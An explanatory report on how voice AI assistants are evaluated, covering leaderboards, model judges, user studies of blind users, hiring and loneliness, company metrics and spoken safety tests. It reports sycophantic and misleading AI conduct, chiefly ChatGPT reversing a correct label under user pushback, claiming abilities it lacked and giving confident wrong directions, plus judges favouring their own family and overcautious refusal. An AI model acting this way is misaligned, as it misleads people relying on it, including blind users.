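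Artificial Analysis also found that ratings generally rise as systems start to reply sooner. A large exception is the second most preferred system, the same Gemini model at its high setting, which takes 2.99 seconds to produce its first sound. But that figure comes from spoken reasoning puzzles, and the model may respond faster in everyday tasks such as ordering a pizza.

In a September snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, most systems with 700 to 800 comparisons have a margin of error of about 27 points either way, and two systems with fewer than 200 comparisons have a margin of about 40. The scores of neighbouring systems often differ by less than these margins.

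The two arenas rank two of OpenAI's voice models in opposite orders. In *Voice Showdown*, GPT-Realtime-1.5 is 42 points below its predecessor, the August 2025 version of GPT Realtime, but in the September snapshot of the Speech Agent Arena it is 56 points above. Both gaps are larger than the margins of error. Language probably explains much of the conflict, which would mean that which model is better depends on the user's language. Over a third of *Voice Showdown*'s comparisons are in languages other than English, and GPT-Realtime-1.5 answered about 20% of non-English prompts in English, twice the rate of its predecessor.

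A rating also summarises results against many opponents, so it can poorly predict the results between a particular pair. The 42-point gap implies that GPT-Realtime-1.5 should lose to its predecessor 56% of the time, but Gosai and colleagues report that it lost about three quarters of the direct comparisons between the two.

GPT-Live's arena ratings are modest given its 75.7% result against Advanced Voice Mode. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists GPT-Live-1 at 984 when paired with GPT-6 Astra and 1,001 when paired with Sol, while GPT-Realtime-1.5 is at 1,000. The results are compatible because Advanced Voice Mode isn't in the arena, and the arena's short errands may give GPT-Live fewer chances to wait through a pause than a ten-minute chat would. A large win over an older ChatGPT feature therefore doesn't imply a clear lead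 over OpenAI's other voice models. Gemini 3.8 Live and Grok Voice 3.0 have ratings above 1,060 and complete almost 95% of their tasks, so an assistant can be both well liked and effective.

### Model judges and the sound of a reply

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use a model to grade replies instead. A model can grade thousands of replies overnight, but its grades may not reflect what a listener would notice.

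*MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 270 spoken conversations that depend on the words, the tone of voice or background sounds. Both people and ten speech systems replied. Human listeners made 1,602 choices between pairs of replies and 1,599 assessments against lists of yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4o Realtime, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Omni-Turbo also judged replies, either from the audio or from transcripts with notes such as "[laughs]".

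On non-verbal cues, the correlation between automatic judges' and people's ratings fell to near zero when the judges worked from the audio, but it was often above 0.85 when they worked from annotated transcripts. So the judges could assess a laugh when it was noted in the transcript, but they couldn't reliably detect it in the recording. Annotating the transcripts solves this problem only if the annotations are accurate.

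Listeners and the three judges disagreed sharply about the human replies. In the conversations with background sounds, listeners rated these replies 1,034, level with the third-best system. The judges rated them 968, 970 and 960, at or next to the bottom of the 11 entries. These gaps are larger than they look because every entry started at 1,000 and a vote between evenly rated entries moved each rating by only two points. A point here is therefore not equivalent to a point in the other arenas.

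Du and colleagues conclude that model judges overvalue long replies, but their figures support this for only some of the judges. People chose the longer reply 12.9 percentage points more often than the shorter one. The gap was 17.3 points for Qwen-Omni-Turbo, 14.2 for GPT-4o Realtime and 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Other researchers have found further weaknesses in judges that receive audio:

- Tone. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) describes pairs of conversations in which the right final reply depends on where the emotion occurs in the user's speech. One judge, DeSTA2.5-Audio, picked the better conversation 48.9% of the time, about as often as a coin toss.
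- Order. In *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), the accuracy of a judge called SpeechJudge differed by an average of 29.4 points depending on whether the correct clip came first or second.
- Cheerfulness. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) removes order effects by playing each pair both ways round. Three of its five judges still favoured happy voices over neutral ones, while human listeners were more divided.

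Turn-taking is just as difficult to judge. *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic judges on whether recorded conversations were acceptable in both content and timing. On real conversations between people and machines, GPT-4o matched the human label 68% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 61%. In one example, commercial models described a badly timed exchange as "smooth". A judge trained for the task reached 77%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 44 conversations, in which case the trained judge's lead over GPT-4o is about four conversations.

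Some judges read a written description of the speech instead of listening to it, as the judge in VideoFDB does. *STEB* (2026) compares three judge designs for grading how well translated speech keeps the speaker's expression. The first judge read full captions of the audio, the second listened to it, and the third read summaries. Only the scores based on summaries correlated significantly with human ratings. *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (2026) warns that a judge that reads descriptions may reward fluent or detailed text about things listeners don't hear.

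### The case for model judges

Automatic judges do much better when they compare whole systems or check explicit criteria. In *MultiTalk* (2026), which tests full-duplex models in conversations with several people, one judge's final scores had a rank correlation of 0.898 with human ratings across 100 samples. *AudioJudge* (2025) reports a correlation above 0.9 for GPT-4o-Audio, even though the model had a bias towards longer replies. The bias mattered mainly when two replies were about equally good, and it didn't favour particular systems, so it had little effect on the ranking. Du and colleagues likewise found good agreement when one system was much better than another.

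People also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any judge can agree with them. *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles* (2025) found an average correlation of 0.253 between two human raters of speaking style, while GPT-4o and Gemini each had a correlation above 0.30 with the human raters. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test with several speakers, the judge agreed with people on 82.6% of judgments, and people agreed with each other on 79.3%. However, the annotators saw the text evidence that the judge had used, which may have drawn them towards its verdicts.

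Some evidence suggests that automatic judges can assess non-verbal sounds. In *NVV-SuperBench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of laughs, sighs and similar sounds in synthetic speech generally tracked human ratings. Gemini was also a judge in MTalk-Bench, so the task must affect how well it judges. Checking whether a clip contains a requested laugh is probably easier than deciding whether a reply responded well to one.

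### Do judges favour their own family?

GPT-4o grades replies from OpenAI's systems in both Full-Duplex-Bench and VideoFDB, so a bias towards its maker could distort the results. The scores in MTalk-Bench allow a rough check. On the yes-or-no criteria, GPT-4o Realtime gave its own replies 77.33 out of 100, and people gave them 77.38. But it scored its three closest rivals 1.6 to 4.5 points lower than people did, so a small bias is possible. Qwen-Omni-Turbo gave its own replies 82.72, compared with 71.82 from people, but it also scored the other systems higher than people did, with an even larger gap for VITA-Audio.

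Studies of judges that grade text give mixed results on whether they favour their own writing or that of related models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a study in which judges from four families of open models scored related models 3.4 to 8.4 points higher. It also cites a test on equally good texts in which eight of 20 judges favoured their own writing and nine marked it down. *M-GATE* (2026) reports a small effect, mostly confined to Google's judge, and *CAREBench* (2026) finds modest leniency towards a judge's own family on child-safety questions.

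The estimates are larger for some judges. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a self-preference ratio of 1.66 for GPT-5 on an instruction-following test, although the 95% interval runs from 1.10 to 2.35. A ratio of 1 would mean no favouritism. A bias of a few points wouldn't hide the difference between GPT-Realtime and Moshi, but it could easily reverse the order of two closely matched systems. Benchmark designers can reduce this risk cheaply by using judges from several companies.

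### The Speech to Speech Index

Combined rankings go one step further and average several tests into one number. The best known for voice models is the Speech to Speech Index from Artificial Analysis. According to Artificial Analysis, four parts count equally:

- accuracy on Big Bench Audio, the spoken reasoning puzzles
- the share of τ-Voice customer-service tasks completed
- preference in the Speech Agent Arena
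- the task success rate in the same arena.

To put preference on a 100-point scale, the company calculates how often people would be expected to choose the system over an imaginary one rated 800:

$$\text{Arena score} = \frac{100}{1 + 10^{(800 - \text{Elo})/400}}.$$

The formula uses the rating a system had when it first became eligible for publication, so later votes don't change its score.

The tests in the index have already changed twice. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the index in June, it averaged Big Bench Audio, τ-Voice and a subset of Full-Duplex-Bench, and GPT-Realtime-2 led with 77.2. In August the company added a preference measure and then replaced Full-Duplex-Bench with task success. GPT-Realtime-2's three original scores still average 77.2, but by December its index score had fallen to 72.5 because the tests had changed. The index no longer directly tests how models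 handle pauses and interruptions, so good timing raises a model's score only if it wins votes or helps complete tasks.

In September 2026, Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking led the index with a launch-day score of 82.6, 1.1 points ahead of GPT-Live-1 with Astra at 81.5, according to Blake (2026) in *Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI*. Each part counts for a quarter of the total, so a 4.4-point difference on any one part would produce that lead. The table gives rough 95% margins for a single strong system, based on the published sample sizes and the arena's intervals.

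| Part of the index | Margin on that part | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: 1,000 questions, 95% correct | ±1.4 | ±0.3 |
| Customer service: 450 calls, 70% completed | ±4.2 | ±1.1 |
| Preference: ±27 Elo points near 1,000 | ±2.8 | ±0.7 |
| Arena task success: about 90% | ±3.7 | ±0.9 |

If these errors are independent, the margin is about 1.6 points for one system's index score and 2.3 points for the difference between two systems' scores. The 1.1-point lead was well within the 2.3-point margin.

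By early December the order had reversed. GPT-Live-1 with Astra now scores 83.3 and Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking 79.1. 凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini 3.8 Live与Extended Thinking实时对话模型* (2026), a launch-day report, gives the Gemini model the same reasoning and customer-service scores as the current leaderboard, so the model's 3.5-point fall must have come from the two arena parts, which dropped by about 14 points combined. The launch-day figures may have been based on too few calls.

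Neither system is near the top any more. Phonic 1.1 leads with 90.1, followed by Phonic 1 (88.9), Grok Voice 3.0 (85.5), Gemini 4 Live (84.7) and GPT-Live-1. Phonic 1.1's lead over Grok is large enough to take seriously, but Grok's lead over Gemini is not. Under the June formula, Gemini 4 Live would lead Grok by 89.3 to 89.0, and the Phonic models wouldn't appear because they have no Full-Duplex-Bench score.

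Systems with nearly equal index scores can also be good at very different things. Gemini 3.8 Live scores 76.0 and Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus scores 75.7, but their arena ratings of 1,063 and 844 imply that people would choose Gemini about 78% of the time. Qwen completes 54.6% of the customer-service tasks, compared with 30.1% for Gemini. A company automating complicated account changes would have reason to pick Qwen, while the developer of an app for casual conversation would probably do better with Gemini.

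## Studies with real users and records from services in use

Question sets, timed tests and arenas measure how an assistant performs in a test, not whether it helps a blind person find a door, helps an employer hire someone who stays, or leaves its users lonelier. User studies and service records come closer to measuring these outcomes. In user studies, researchers follow what happens to people who use an assistant, sometimes after assigning them to it at random. Service records are counts that a company keeps about its own product, such as the number of phone calls that ended without a transfer to a person.

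### Blind users and ChatGPT's live video

*Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) reports an observational study of eight people using ChatGPT's Advanced Voice with Video, which OpenAI released in December 2024. Six were blind and two had low vision. Each spent about two hours with the researchers in unfamiliar places, indoors and outdoors. Four of the nine tasks involved objects, such as picking out the chocolate bar with the most cocoa, and five involved places, such as finding an umbrella in a room, locating a lift, or describing the surroundings so that a driver could find the participant.

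ChatGPT did well when the answer was in clear view and nothing moved. It correctly compared the cocoa percentages on three chocolate bars. When glare hid a label, it told the participant to tilt the bar away from the light, and then it read the label aloud. One woman with some sight in one eye couldn't make out the glass doors of a building and asked for another landmark. ChatGPT told her to head for the bright area, and she reached the entrance by following the light and listening for people.

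ChatGPT did badly when it had to wait for something to change. One participant said he would rotate a spice bottle and asked ChatGPT to tell him when it could read the main label. ChatGPT agreed, then said nothing while he turned the bottle all the way round. All eight participants tried to get running descriptions and none succeeded, although ChatGPT told several of them it could provide them. So they asked the same short questions over and over. One participant asked "Do you see the umbrella?" eighteen times before ChatGPT found it.

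The Omni-Life results show the same weakness in newer systems. But Chang and colleagues' participants could ask again, and often got their answer eventually. A score from recorded video may therefore underestimate how often persistent users get help, and it doesn't measure how tiring the process is.

ChatGPT's directions were mostly wrong or unclear. It described a staircase behind one participant, but the researchers' video showed none. It told another that the lift was behind a wooden door, then gave typical building layouts as the basis for this assumption. It also did not keep track of where people had been, and sent them back after they had turned round. Chang and colleagues list distance estimates among the inaccuracies that severely limit its use for navigation.

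The most worrying failures were ones a blind user could not easily notice. A participant held up two spray bottles, both scented with ruby grapefruit, and ChatGPT identified them correctly. When she asked whether it was sure the scent wasn't peppermint citrus, ChatGPT changed its answer and then insisted that the label read peppermint citrus. Another participant asked about the calories in some juice cartons and heard that juice typically has 150 to 170 per serving, but the cartons in that task were labelled 35 or 100. Such a guess can earn points on an image benchmark, but the participant needed the figure on the carton.

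ChatGPT's cheerful tone made matters worse. It told people they were almost there while sending them the wrong way, which one participant said could be dangerous for someone about to step off an edge. ChatGPT displays a warning not to use live video for navigation, but the warning disappeared quickly and screen readers couldn't read it.

With eight participants and no second system for comparison, the study can't show how often such failures happen. Participants could also abandon tasks, and the study reported no success rates. But all eight were met with the same silence when they asked for running descriptions, so that failure was clearly not due to chance.

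The system tested in the study is old, though ChatGPT still used Advanced for live video as of late October 2026. OpenAI may have improved the model behind Advanced since then, so the study is good evidence about the system in early 2025 but only a reason to check today's version.

### Slower replies, faster tasks

*Sighted by Default* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a newer study presented at a conference in November 2026, provides some of the missing numbers. Nine blind or low-vision people tried three assistants. Doubao is a Chinese app with live video. Be My AI, which was made for blind users, answers questions about single photos. The researchers built the third assistant, VIA-Agent, on one of Doubao's models and instructed it to keep track of the user's goal, answer briefly and admit when it was unsure.

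Every participant did nine tasks with each assistant, for a total of 243 trials. Six of the tasks involved walking to a destination, and three involved finding and grasping an object.

| | Doubao | Be My AI | VIA-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct directions | 64.5% | 28.6% | 80.1% |
| Correct object identification | 88.7% | 30.8% | 94.2% |
| Replies with unhelpful visual language | 89.8% | 81.8% | 31.3% |
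| Median response latency | 2.3 s | 7.4 s | 2.8 s |

"Unhelpful visual language" means phrases such as "you can see", or descriptions by colour alone, that didn't help with the task. ChatGPT also used such language in the earlier study, where it asked blind participants to read labels for it. Like ChatGPT, Doubao was better with objects than with directions, and about a third of its directions were wrong. It sometimes relied on online information about a destination instead of what the camera showed.

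Live video had a clear advantage over photos. People using Be My AI, which relies on photos, ran out of time on nearly every walk. With the two live video assistants, they completed 80.3% of all tasks using Doubao and 88.9% using VIA-Agent. The difference between those two rates was not statistically significant, but participants were significantly faster with VIA-Agent, taking 91.7 seconds per task compared with 116.7 with Doubao.

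People finished tasks faster with VIA-Agent than with Doubao, even though each reply took half a second longer to arrive. They needed 4.3 exchanges per task with VIA-Agent and 5.9 with Doubao, because VIA-Agent's answers were more useful. Doubao would rank first in a test of response latency, and a company that treated more conversation as a sign of success would also rank it first.

Zhao and colleagues designed VIA-Agent themselves and refined it with two blind people on the same kinds of task, so its lead might be smaller on other tasks. The results also depend heavily on the route. With Doubao, an uncluttered indoor walk took 94 seconds on average and a crowded one took 160. Since all three assistants were tested under the same conditions, the choice of route affects the absolute figures more than the comparison between assistants.

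### Job interviews by voice

Small studies work well for finding failures, but measuring a modest effect on people's lives requires many more participants. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind, conducted with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm hiring for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications and found 67,056 eligible.

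The firm then randomly assigned the eligible applicants to three groups. It gave 40,103 an interview with an AI voice agent, gave 13,557 an interview with a human recruiter, and let the remaining 13,396 choose between the two. The agent was a cascade that followed the recruiters' interview guide, told applicants that it was an AI, and could ask follow-up questions. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions after reviewing each interview together with a standardised test of language and analytical skills.

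Chance alone determined who got which interviewer, so the two groups should have been alike in skill, motivation and everything else. A difference in outcomes too large to be luck must then come from which interviewer people got.

| Outcome, as a share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
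| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

The AI interviews led to about ten more offers, ten more job starts and eight more lasting hires per thousand applicants. The 95% interval for the extra offers is roughly 5 to 16 per thousand. These figures already account for interviews that went wrong, because they include everyone assigned to the AI. Among the transcripts of AI interviews, 7% ended in a technical failure and 5% ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI.

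The AI interviews led to more people starting work, but those people were no more likely to stay than people who started after a human interview. A month later, 82% of both groups were still in the job (2,172 of 2,653 after an AI interview and 626 of 763 after a human one). The last row is therefore not evidence that the AI found more loyal workers. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, a summary from Jabarian's university, gets this slightly wrong by describing a 6% advantage in retention among people who had started work. In the paper, that figure applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never turned up.

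Two differences may explain why more applicants interviewed by the AI got offers. The AI covered at least ten of the 14 possible topics in half of its interviews, while human recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs. Applicants' answers to the AI also had more of the features that predicted an offer in human interviews, such as a larger number of exchanges.

In the human group, however, recruiters assessed interviews they had conducted themselves, while in the AI group they assessed recordings and transcripts of interviews conducted by the AI. The experiment can't separate the effect of changing the interviewer from the effect of changing how interviews were assessed. Recruiters gave the AI interviews slightly higher scores, although applicants in that group did slightly worse on the language test, so the recruiters may have been more lenient. But if leniency alone explained the extra offers,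 they should have gone to weaker candidates who were less likely to start. Of those who accepted an offer, 73% started the job after an AI interview, compared with 69% after a human one. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the workers hired.

The applicants' opinions would not have predicted these results. In a survey that 14% of invited applicants completed, respondents rated the AI interviews as significantly less natural than the human ones, but were about as likely to recommend the firm after either. Recruiters' predictions were even less accurate, with nearly half expecting worse retention after AI interviews and only 13% expecting better. For this job, naturalness was a poor guide to usefulness. The agent had to cover a list of topics with thousands of people, and consistency seems to have mattered more than sounding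 natural.

However, recruiters took longer to make offer decisions after AI interviews. Among people hired after a remote interview, the median was 6.7 days, compared with 2.6 days after recruiters' own interviews, although the AI spoke to applicants sooner. The whole process took a median of 22 days with the AI and 19 without it, a difference that was only borderline significant. A test of the voice agent alone would have missed the delay because it came from the recruiters, after the interview.

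The experiment is strong evidence about one firm's interviews. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, notes that the experiment covered a single provider, labour market and type of job, which limits how far the results carry over. Jabarian similarly says in the Chicago Booth article that voice AI is probably best suited to high-volume, structured roles. He took an unpaid advisory position at PSG after the study ended, but he and Henkel had registered the experiment in advance, and the firm had no role in the analysis.

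The more important limit for measuring progress in voice assistants is that Jabarian and Henkel compared an AI only with people, not with an older or newer AI. The results show that a cascade from early 2025 was already good enough for this job, but they don't show how much a full-duplex model would add. It might add little in an interview with a fixed list of topics.

### Four weeks of text or voice

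Using an assistant over a longer period can have effects that neither the user nor the company is looking for. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI (2025) studied 981 people who used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, over four weeks. They asked participants to use it for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. The engaging voice was more expressive and also said warmer things. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked.

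Participants filled in questionnaires at the start and end about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of one's life.

For the same amount of daily use, people who used either voice ended the study slightly less lonely and slightly less dependent than people who used text. The coefficients for loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4, were −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging one. For dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5, they were −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one.

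The phrase "for the same amount of daily use" matters a great deal. Voice also made people use ChatGPT for longer. They averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. A simplified version of the researchers' statistical model is

$$Y_4 = a + b\,Y_0 + c\,V + d\,T,$$

where $Y_0$ and $Y_4$ are a person's scores at the start and after four weeks, $V$ is 1 for voice and 0 for text, and $T$ is daily time. The coefficient $c$ compares voice and text users who spent equally long with ChatGPT. But someone who gets a voice assistant will tend to use it more, by an amount $\Delta T$. If the extra time itself has an effect, the full effect of getting the voice is

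$$c + d\,\Delta T.$$

For dependence on the engaging voice, $c$ was −0.11 and $d$ was +0.10, so the extra time could cancel some or all of the benefit that $c$ suggests.

The experiment can't establish whether time spent with ChatGPT has an effect of its own. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier, saw less of other people, and had higher dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for where they started on these measures. But Fang and colleagues didn't assign people to heavy or light use, so someone going through a bad month might have both felt lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more.

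The advantage of voice also shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. At high daily use, people with that voice socialised less and reported more problematic use than people with text. The average therefore combines opposite patterns, and a voice that seems harmless or mildly helpful at five minutes a day might not be at twenty. Few participants used it that much, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day.

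The study also cannot show whether ChatGPT made people less lonely than they would have been without it, because there was no group without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly across all the groups, but so did time spent with other people. The researchers mention holidays and the time of year as possible explanations.

In an exploratory analysis, a language model classified 14.2% of ChatGPT's messages in the engaging voice as ignoring the user's boundaries, compared with 3.2% of those in text. Fang and colleagues suggest that the voice may have cut people off before they could put their thoughts into words. If so, better handling of pauses could affect how people feel as well as how a conversation flows. The study didn't test that explanation, and the model may have misclassified interruptions as a lack of tact.

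OpenAI has since replaced the voices in this study too. When GPT-Live took over from Advanced Voice Mode, the company announced that it would monitor emotional reliance over the longer term. It's hard to predict from the 2025 results what OpenAI will find. The more expressive voice wasn't consistently worse than the neutral one, so we can't assume that a more human-sounding assistant makes people more dependent.

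### What companies count

A company that runs a voice service can count what happens in every conversation without recruiting participants, but some common counts are easy to misread.

| Count | What the company hopes it means | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer interruptions | The assistant recognises pauses | It waits longer before every reply |
| More completed calls | It solves more problems | Callers give up, or wrongly believe the problem is solved |
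| Fewer transfers to a person | Callers don't need one | It has become harder to reach one |
| More repeat use | People find it useful | The first attempt failed, or people have become dependent |

The eighteen questions about the umbrella and the longer conversations with the engaging voice would both look like heavy engagement in a usage log, whether or not the conversations benefited anyone. If a company counted every call without a transfer as completed, it would include Mei Patel's call in τ-Voice, although Gemini Live never exchanged her puzzle.

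Suppose a restaurant's voice assistant takes 1,000 calls and transfers 300 to staff. The owner could report that it handled 70% of calls. If 90 of the other 700 callers hung up in frustration and 50 ended up with a wrong booking, the assistant served only 56% of callers properly. Somebody would have to check the bookings or phone people back to find that out.

Comparing completion rates from two periods can also mislead, because the mix of calls may have changed. Suppose an assistant completes 80% of reservations and 40% of food orders. If calls are split evenly between the two, it completes 60% overall. If reservations rise to three quarters of calls, perhaps because of a holiday, the overall rate rises to 70%, although the assistant is no better at either task. A new model launched that week could appear to have caused the increase.

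### Speak and Yelp

Readers would need a lot of context to interpret the two customer reports in OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-Live-1 for developers. For example, Speak reported almost 80% fewer interruptions, and OpenAI mentions alongside this figure that the language tutor gave learners more time to think before it responded.

Counting interruptions makes sense because people speaking a foreign language pause often, and a tutor that interrupts those pauses deprives them of practice. But the tutor may interrupt less only because it waits longer before every reply. The announcement doesn't report how quickly the tutor replied to learners who had finished speaking. It also gives no starting rate. A drop from 20 interruptions per hundred turns to 4 would greatly improve a lesson, but learners might not notice a drop from 2 to 0.4.

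Yelp uses GPT-Live-1 in Yelp Host, which answers restaurants' phones and takes reservations and food orders. Its chief technology officer reports "meaningful improvements in call handling rates", without giving a number or saying what counts as handling a call. He also says that callers now speak in fuller, more natural sentences. That observation is vaguer than Speak's figure but more interesting in one way, because he describes people changing how they talk in response to the assistant.

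Both reports come from an announcement by OpenAI, which sells the model and chose which customers to quote. It would probably not have quoted a customer whose calls got worse. A third customer in the announcement praises GPT-Live-1 for simplifying its code base by 80%, which matters to its engineers but isn't evidence of better service for callers. It's still reasonable to believe Speak's learners were interrupted less, because the timed tests suggest the same of a full-duplex model. The size of the improvement is much less certain, and Yelp's report shows little more than that the company is satisfied.

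PSG could have published only the favorable results, that its voice agent raised job offers by 12% and that 78% of applicants chose the AI when they had a choice. Because it gave outside researchers its records, readers also know about the crashed calls, the refusals and the slower decisions. The records also showed that applicants who chose the AI had lower test scores than those who chose a human. Comparing those two groups would have made the AI look worse than it was, so only the randomly assigned groups allow a fair comparison.

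### Causal evidence about current models

Service records have the advantage of being up to date. Speak and Yelp reported on a model the day it was released to developers. *Sighted by Default* tested a prototype running on a model with a July 2025 date in its name, and the paper appeared at its conference 16 months later. Over roughly the same period, the best voice score on the τ-Voice customer-service tasks more than doubled. Readers who want to know how today's assistants affect people therefore have only thin evidence about new models, because the more careful evidence is about older ones.

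Random assignment doesn't require this delay, though. PSG assigned applicants at random during its ordinary work, and Jabarian and Henkel had a paper ready about ten weeks after the last application arrived. A company could compare two versions of a voice model the same way, by sending each new caller to one of them at random and checking later whether the problem was solved. OpenAI's silent test of GPT-Live came close to this, but users heard only the old model, so the test could reveal faults in the system but not the new model's effects on users.

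Such an experiment needn't be large. If $p$ is the average share of problems solved and $\delta$ is the difference that the company wants to detect, it needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

callers per version to have an 80% chance of finding it. For an improvement from 60% to 65%, that is about 1,500 callers each, which a busy phone line could reach within days. Effects on loneliness would still take weeks or months to appear, and there the model may well change before the answer arrives.

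## Safety testing of voice and vision assistants

Developers test for harm before release because they can't wait for service records to reveal it. A common method is to send a model harmful requests and count how many it refuses. But a good score on typed requests doesn't guarantee that the model is safe in a spoken conversation. "How do I use a power drill to make holes in the wall?" is an ordinary question from an adult, but an assistant that hears a young child ask it should probably suggest fetching a grown-up. When someone asks about a medical diagnosis, other people may be within earshot. A user can also interrupt a refusal halfway through, or may hear a harmful sentence before a filter detects it.

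### Typed and spoken requests

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight speech models or model versions in English and Chinese. When the words themselves were harmful, the models refused about as often in speech as in text. Most refused more than 91% of plainly harmful requests. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of English requests when they were typed but 92.1% when they were spoken clearly. That is a big improvement on LLaMA-Omni, which refused only 11% of spoken harmful requests in 2024. Refusals fell sharply under pressure over several turns, more so in text than in speech.

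Speech affected how models handled account numbers and passwords much more. When a request contained one and asked the model to repeat, format, check or save it, Gemini 3 Pro disclosed the secret 23.9% of the time in text and 77.7% in clear speech. It's debatable whether that counts as a failure, since a phone agent often has to read a number back to make sure it heard correctly. But anyone nearby can hear the number, unlike text on a screen.

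Other comparisons of typed and spoken requests give mixed results. In *RedVox* (2026), typed prompts had the lowest odds of getting a harmful reply, with an odds ratio of 0.38, which would turn a 10% rate of harmful replies into about 4%. The size of the effect differed between models. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) reports only small differences in how toxic replies were, with one model worse in speech and another in text. A developer therefore can't estimate a spoken safety score by subtracting a fixed amount from the typed one.

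### Hearing a child and acting on it

Wang and colleagues also wrote requests whose words were harmless but whose audio gave a reason for caution. In one, a speaker with slurred speech asks how to start a car and drive away. The researchers told every model that the speaker, the delivery and the background might matter. They counted a reply as aware only if it mentioned the relevant cue and then either gave a warning or declined.

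To find out why models failed, the researchers asked them directly about each cue, such as whether the speaker was a child or an adult. They also reran the requests with the cue written out in words. The table gives the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

| Cue | Identified the cue when asked | Took it into account when heard | Took it into account when written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's voice | 83.1% | 39.5% | 85.0% |
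| Child in the background | 84.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% |
| Slurred speech | 92.5% | 76.1% | 92.0% |
| Angry voice | 64.3% | 16.3% | 32.0% |

Gemini could usually tell that a child was speaking, and it usually responded well when the text mentioned a child, but it often ignored the voice. The gap was larger for Qwen3-Omni, which recognised a child's voice 90% of the time but took it into account in 0.5% of its replies. GPT-4o's audio version answered all of the children's requests directly. Gemini mostly failed to respond to anger, however, even when the text described it.

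The scoring may understate how safe the replies were, because a model that gave good general safety advice without mentioning the child got no credit. Most of the speech was synthetic. When the researchers replaced it with human recordings for four of the cues, average scores changed by at most 3.2 points, but they didn't re-record the child's voice or the slurred speech.

An assistant that acts on a speaker's voice must also judge the speaker's age correctly, and models are unreliable at that. Stewart, Kraus and Casal (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, tested three models on recordings of children under 13. The models judged the child to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses. In one case, a software library had encoded the recordings twice without any warning, a fault that a test of the model alone would have missed. A model given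 those recordings placed children aged 5 to 10 in their thirties and forties, with made-up explanations.

Assistants can also be too cautious. An assistant that refuses every request would get a perfect score on a safety test that counts only unsafe replies. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests whether models refuse requests that sound harmful but are harmless in the context of the background audio.

### A head injury, spoken and typed

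Besides refusing harmful requests, a safe assistant may also need to offer advice that the user didn't ask for. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Same Protector*, wrote a 120-word first-person account of being pushed down the stairs during an argument and getting a bump on the forehead. Ten people recorded it. In July 2026 the researchers gave the account to Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok 30 times each through their text apps, voice apps and developer interfaces.

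In the text apps, Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok told the user to get medical care every time. In the voice apps, Claude and Gemini each did so in 25 of 30 replies, GPT in 21 and Grok in 10. The drop for Claude and Gemini is on the border of what chance could produce, but the drops for GPT and Grok are too large to be due to chance.

Shorter replies explain only part of the decline. Grok's typical reply shrank from 388 words in text to 42 in voice, but GPT's replies stayed about the same length and still omitted the advice more often. Speech alone doesn't explain it either. Through the developer interfaces, where three of the models received the recordings and Claude received a transcript with measurements of the sound, every reply included advice to seek medical care. None of those 120 replies included a question about whether the user was safe, though the voice apps' replies sometimes did.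 The apps and the developer interfaces ran different models, so the study can't identify the cause, but it shows that a safety result for one product may not hold for another with the same brand name.

Lee and colleagues used only one story and graded only the first reply. A voice assistant might reasonably ask about dizziness first and recommend a doctor in its next turn. GPT asked about the user's safety or injuries in 15 of its 30 spoken replies, so it may have been about to recommend one. Grok asked in only four. The GPT results also came from ChatGPT's Work interface, which is meant for tasks, so they are weak evidence about an ordinary conversation with GPT-Live.

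### What a transcript leaves out

In *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations*, Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) compared spoken and text replies from the same model, OpenAI's gpt-realtime. They wrote 38 scripts in which a user confides in the model about a problem such as depression or bereavement. In the seventh and final turn, the user asks it, for example, to be their therapist or to check in on them every day. The user's side was always spoken, so only the format of the model's replies changed.

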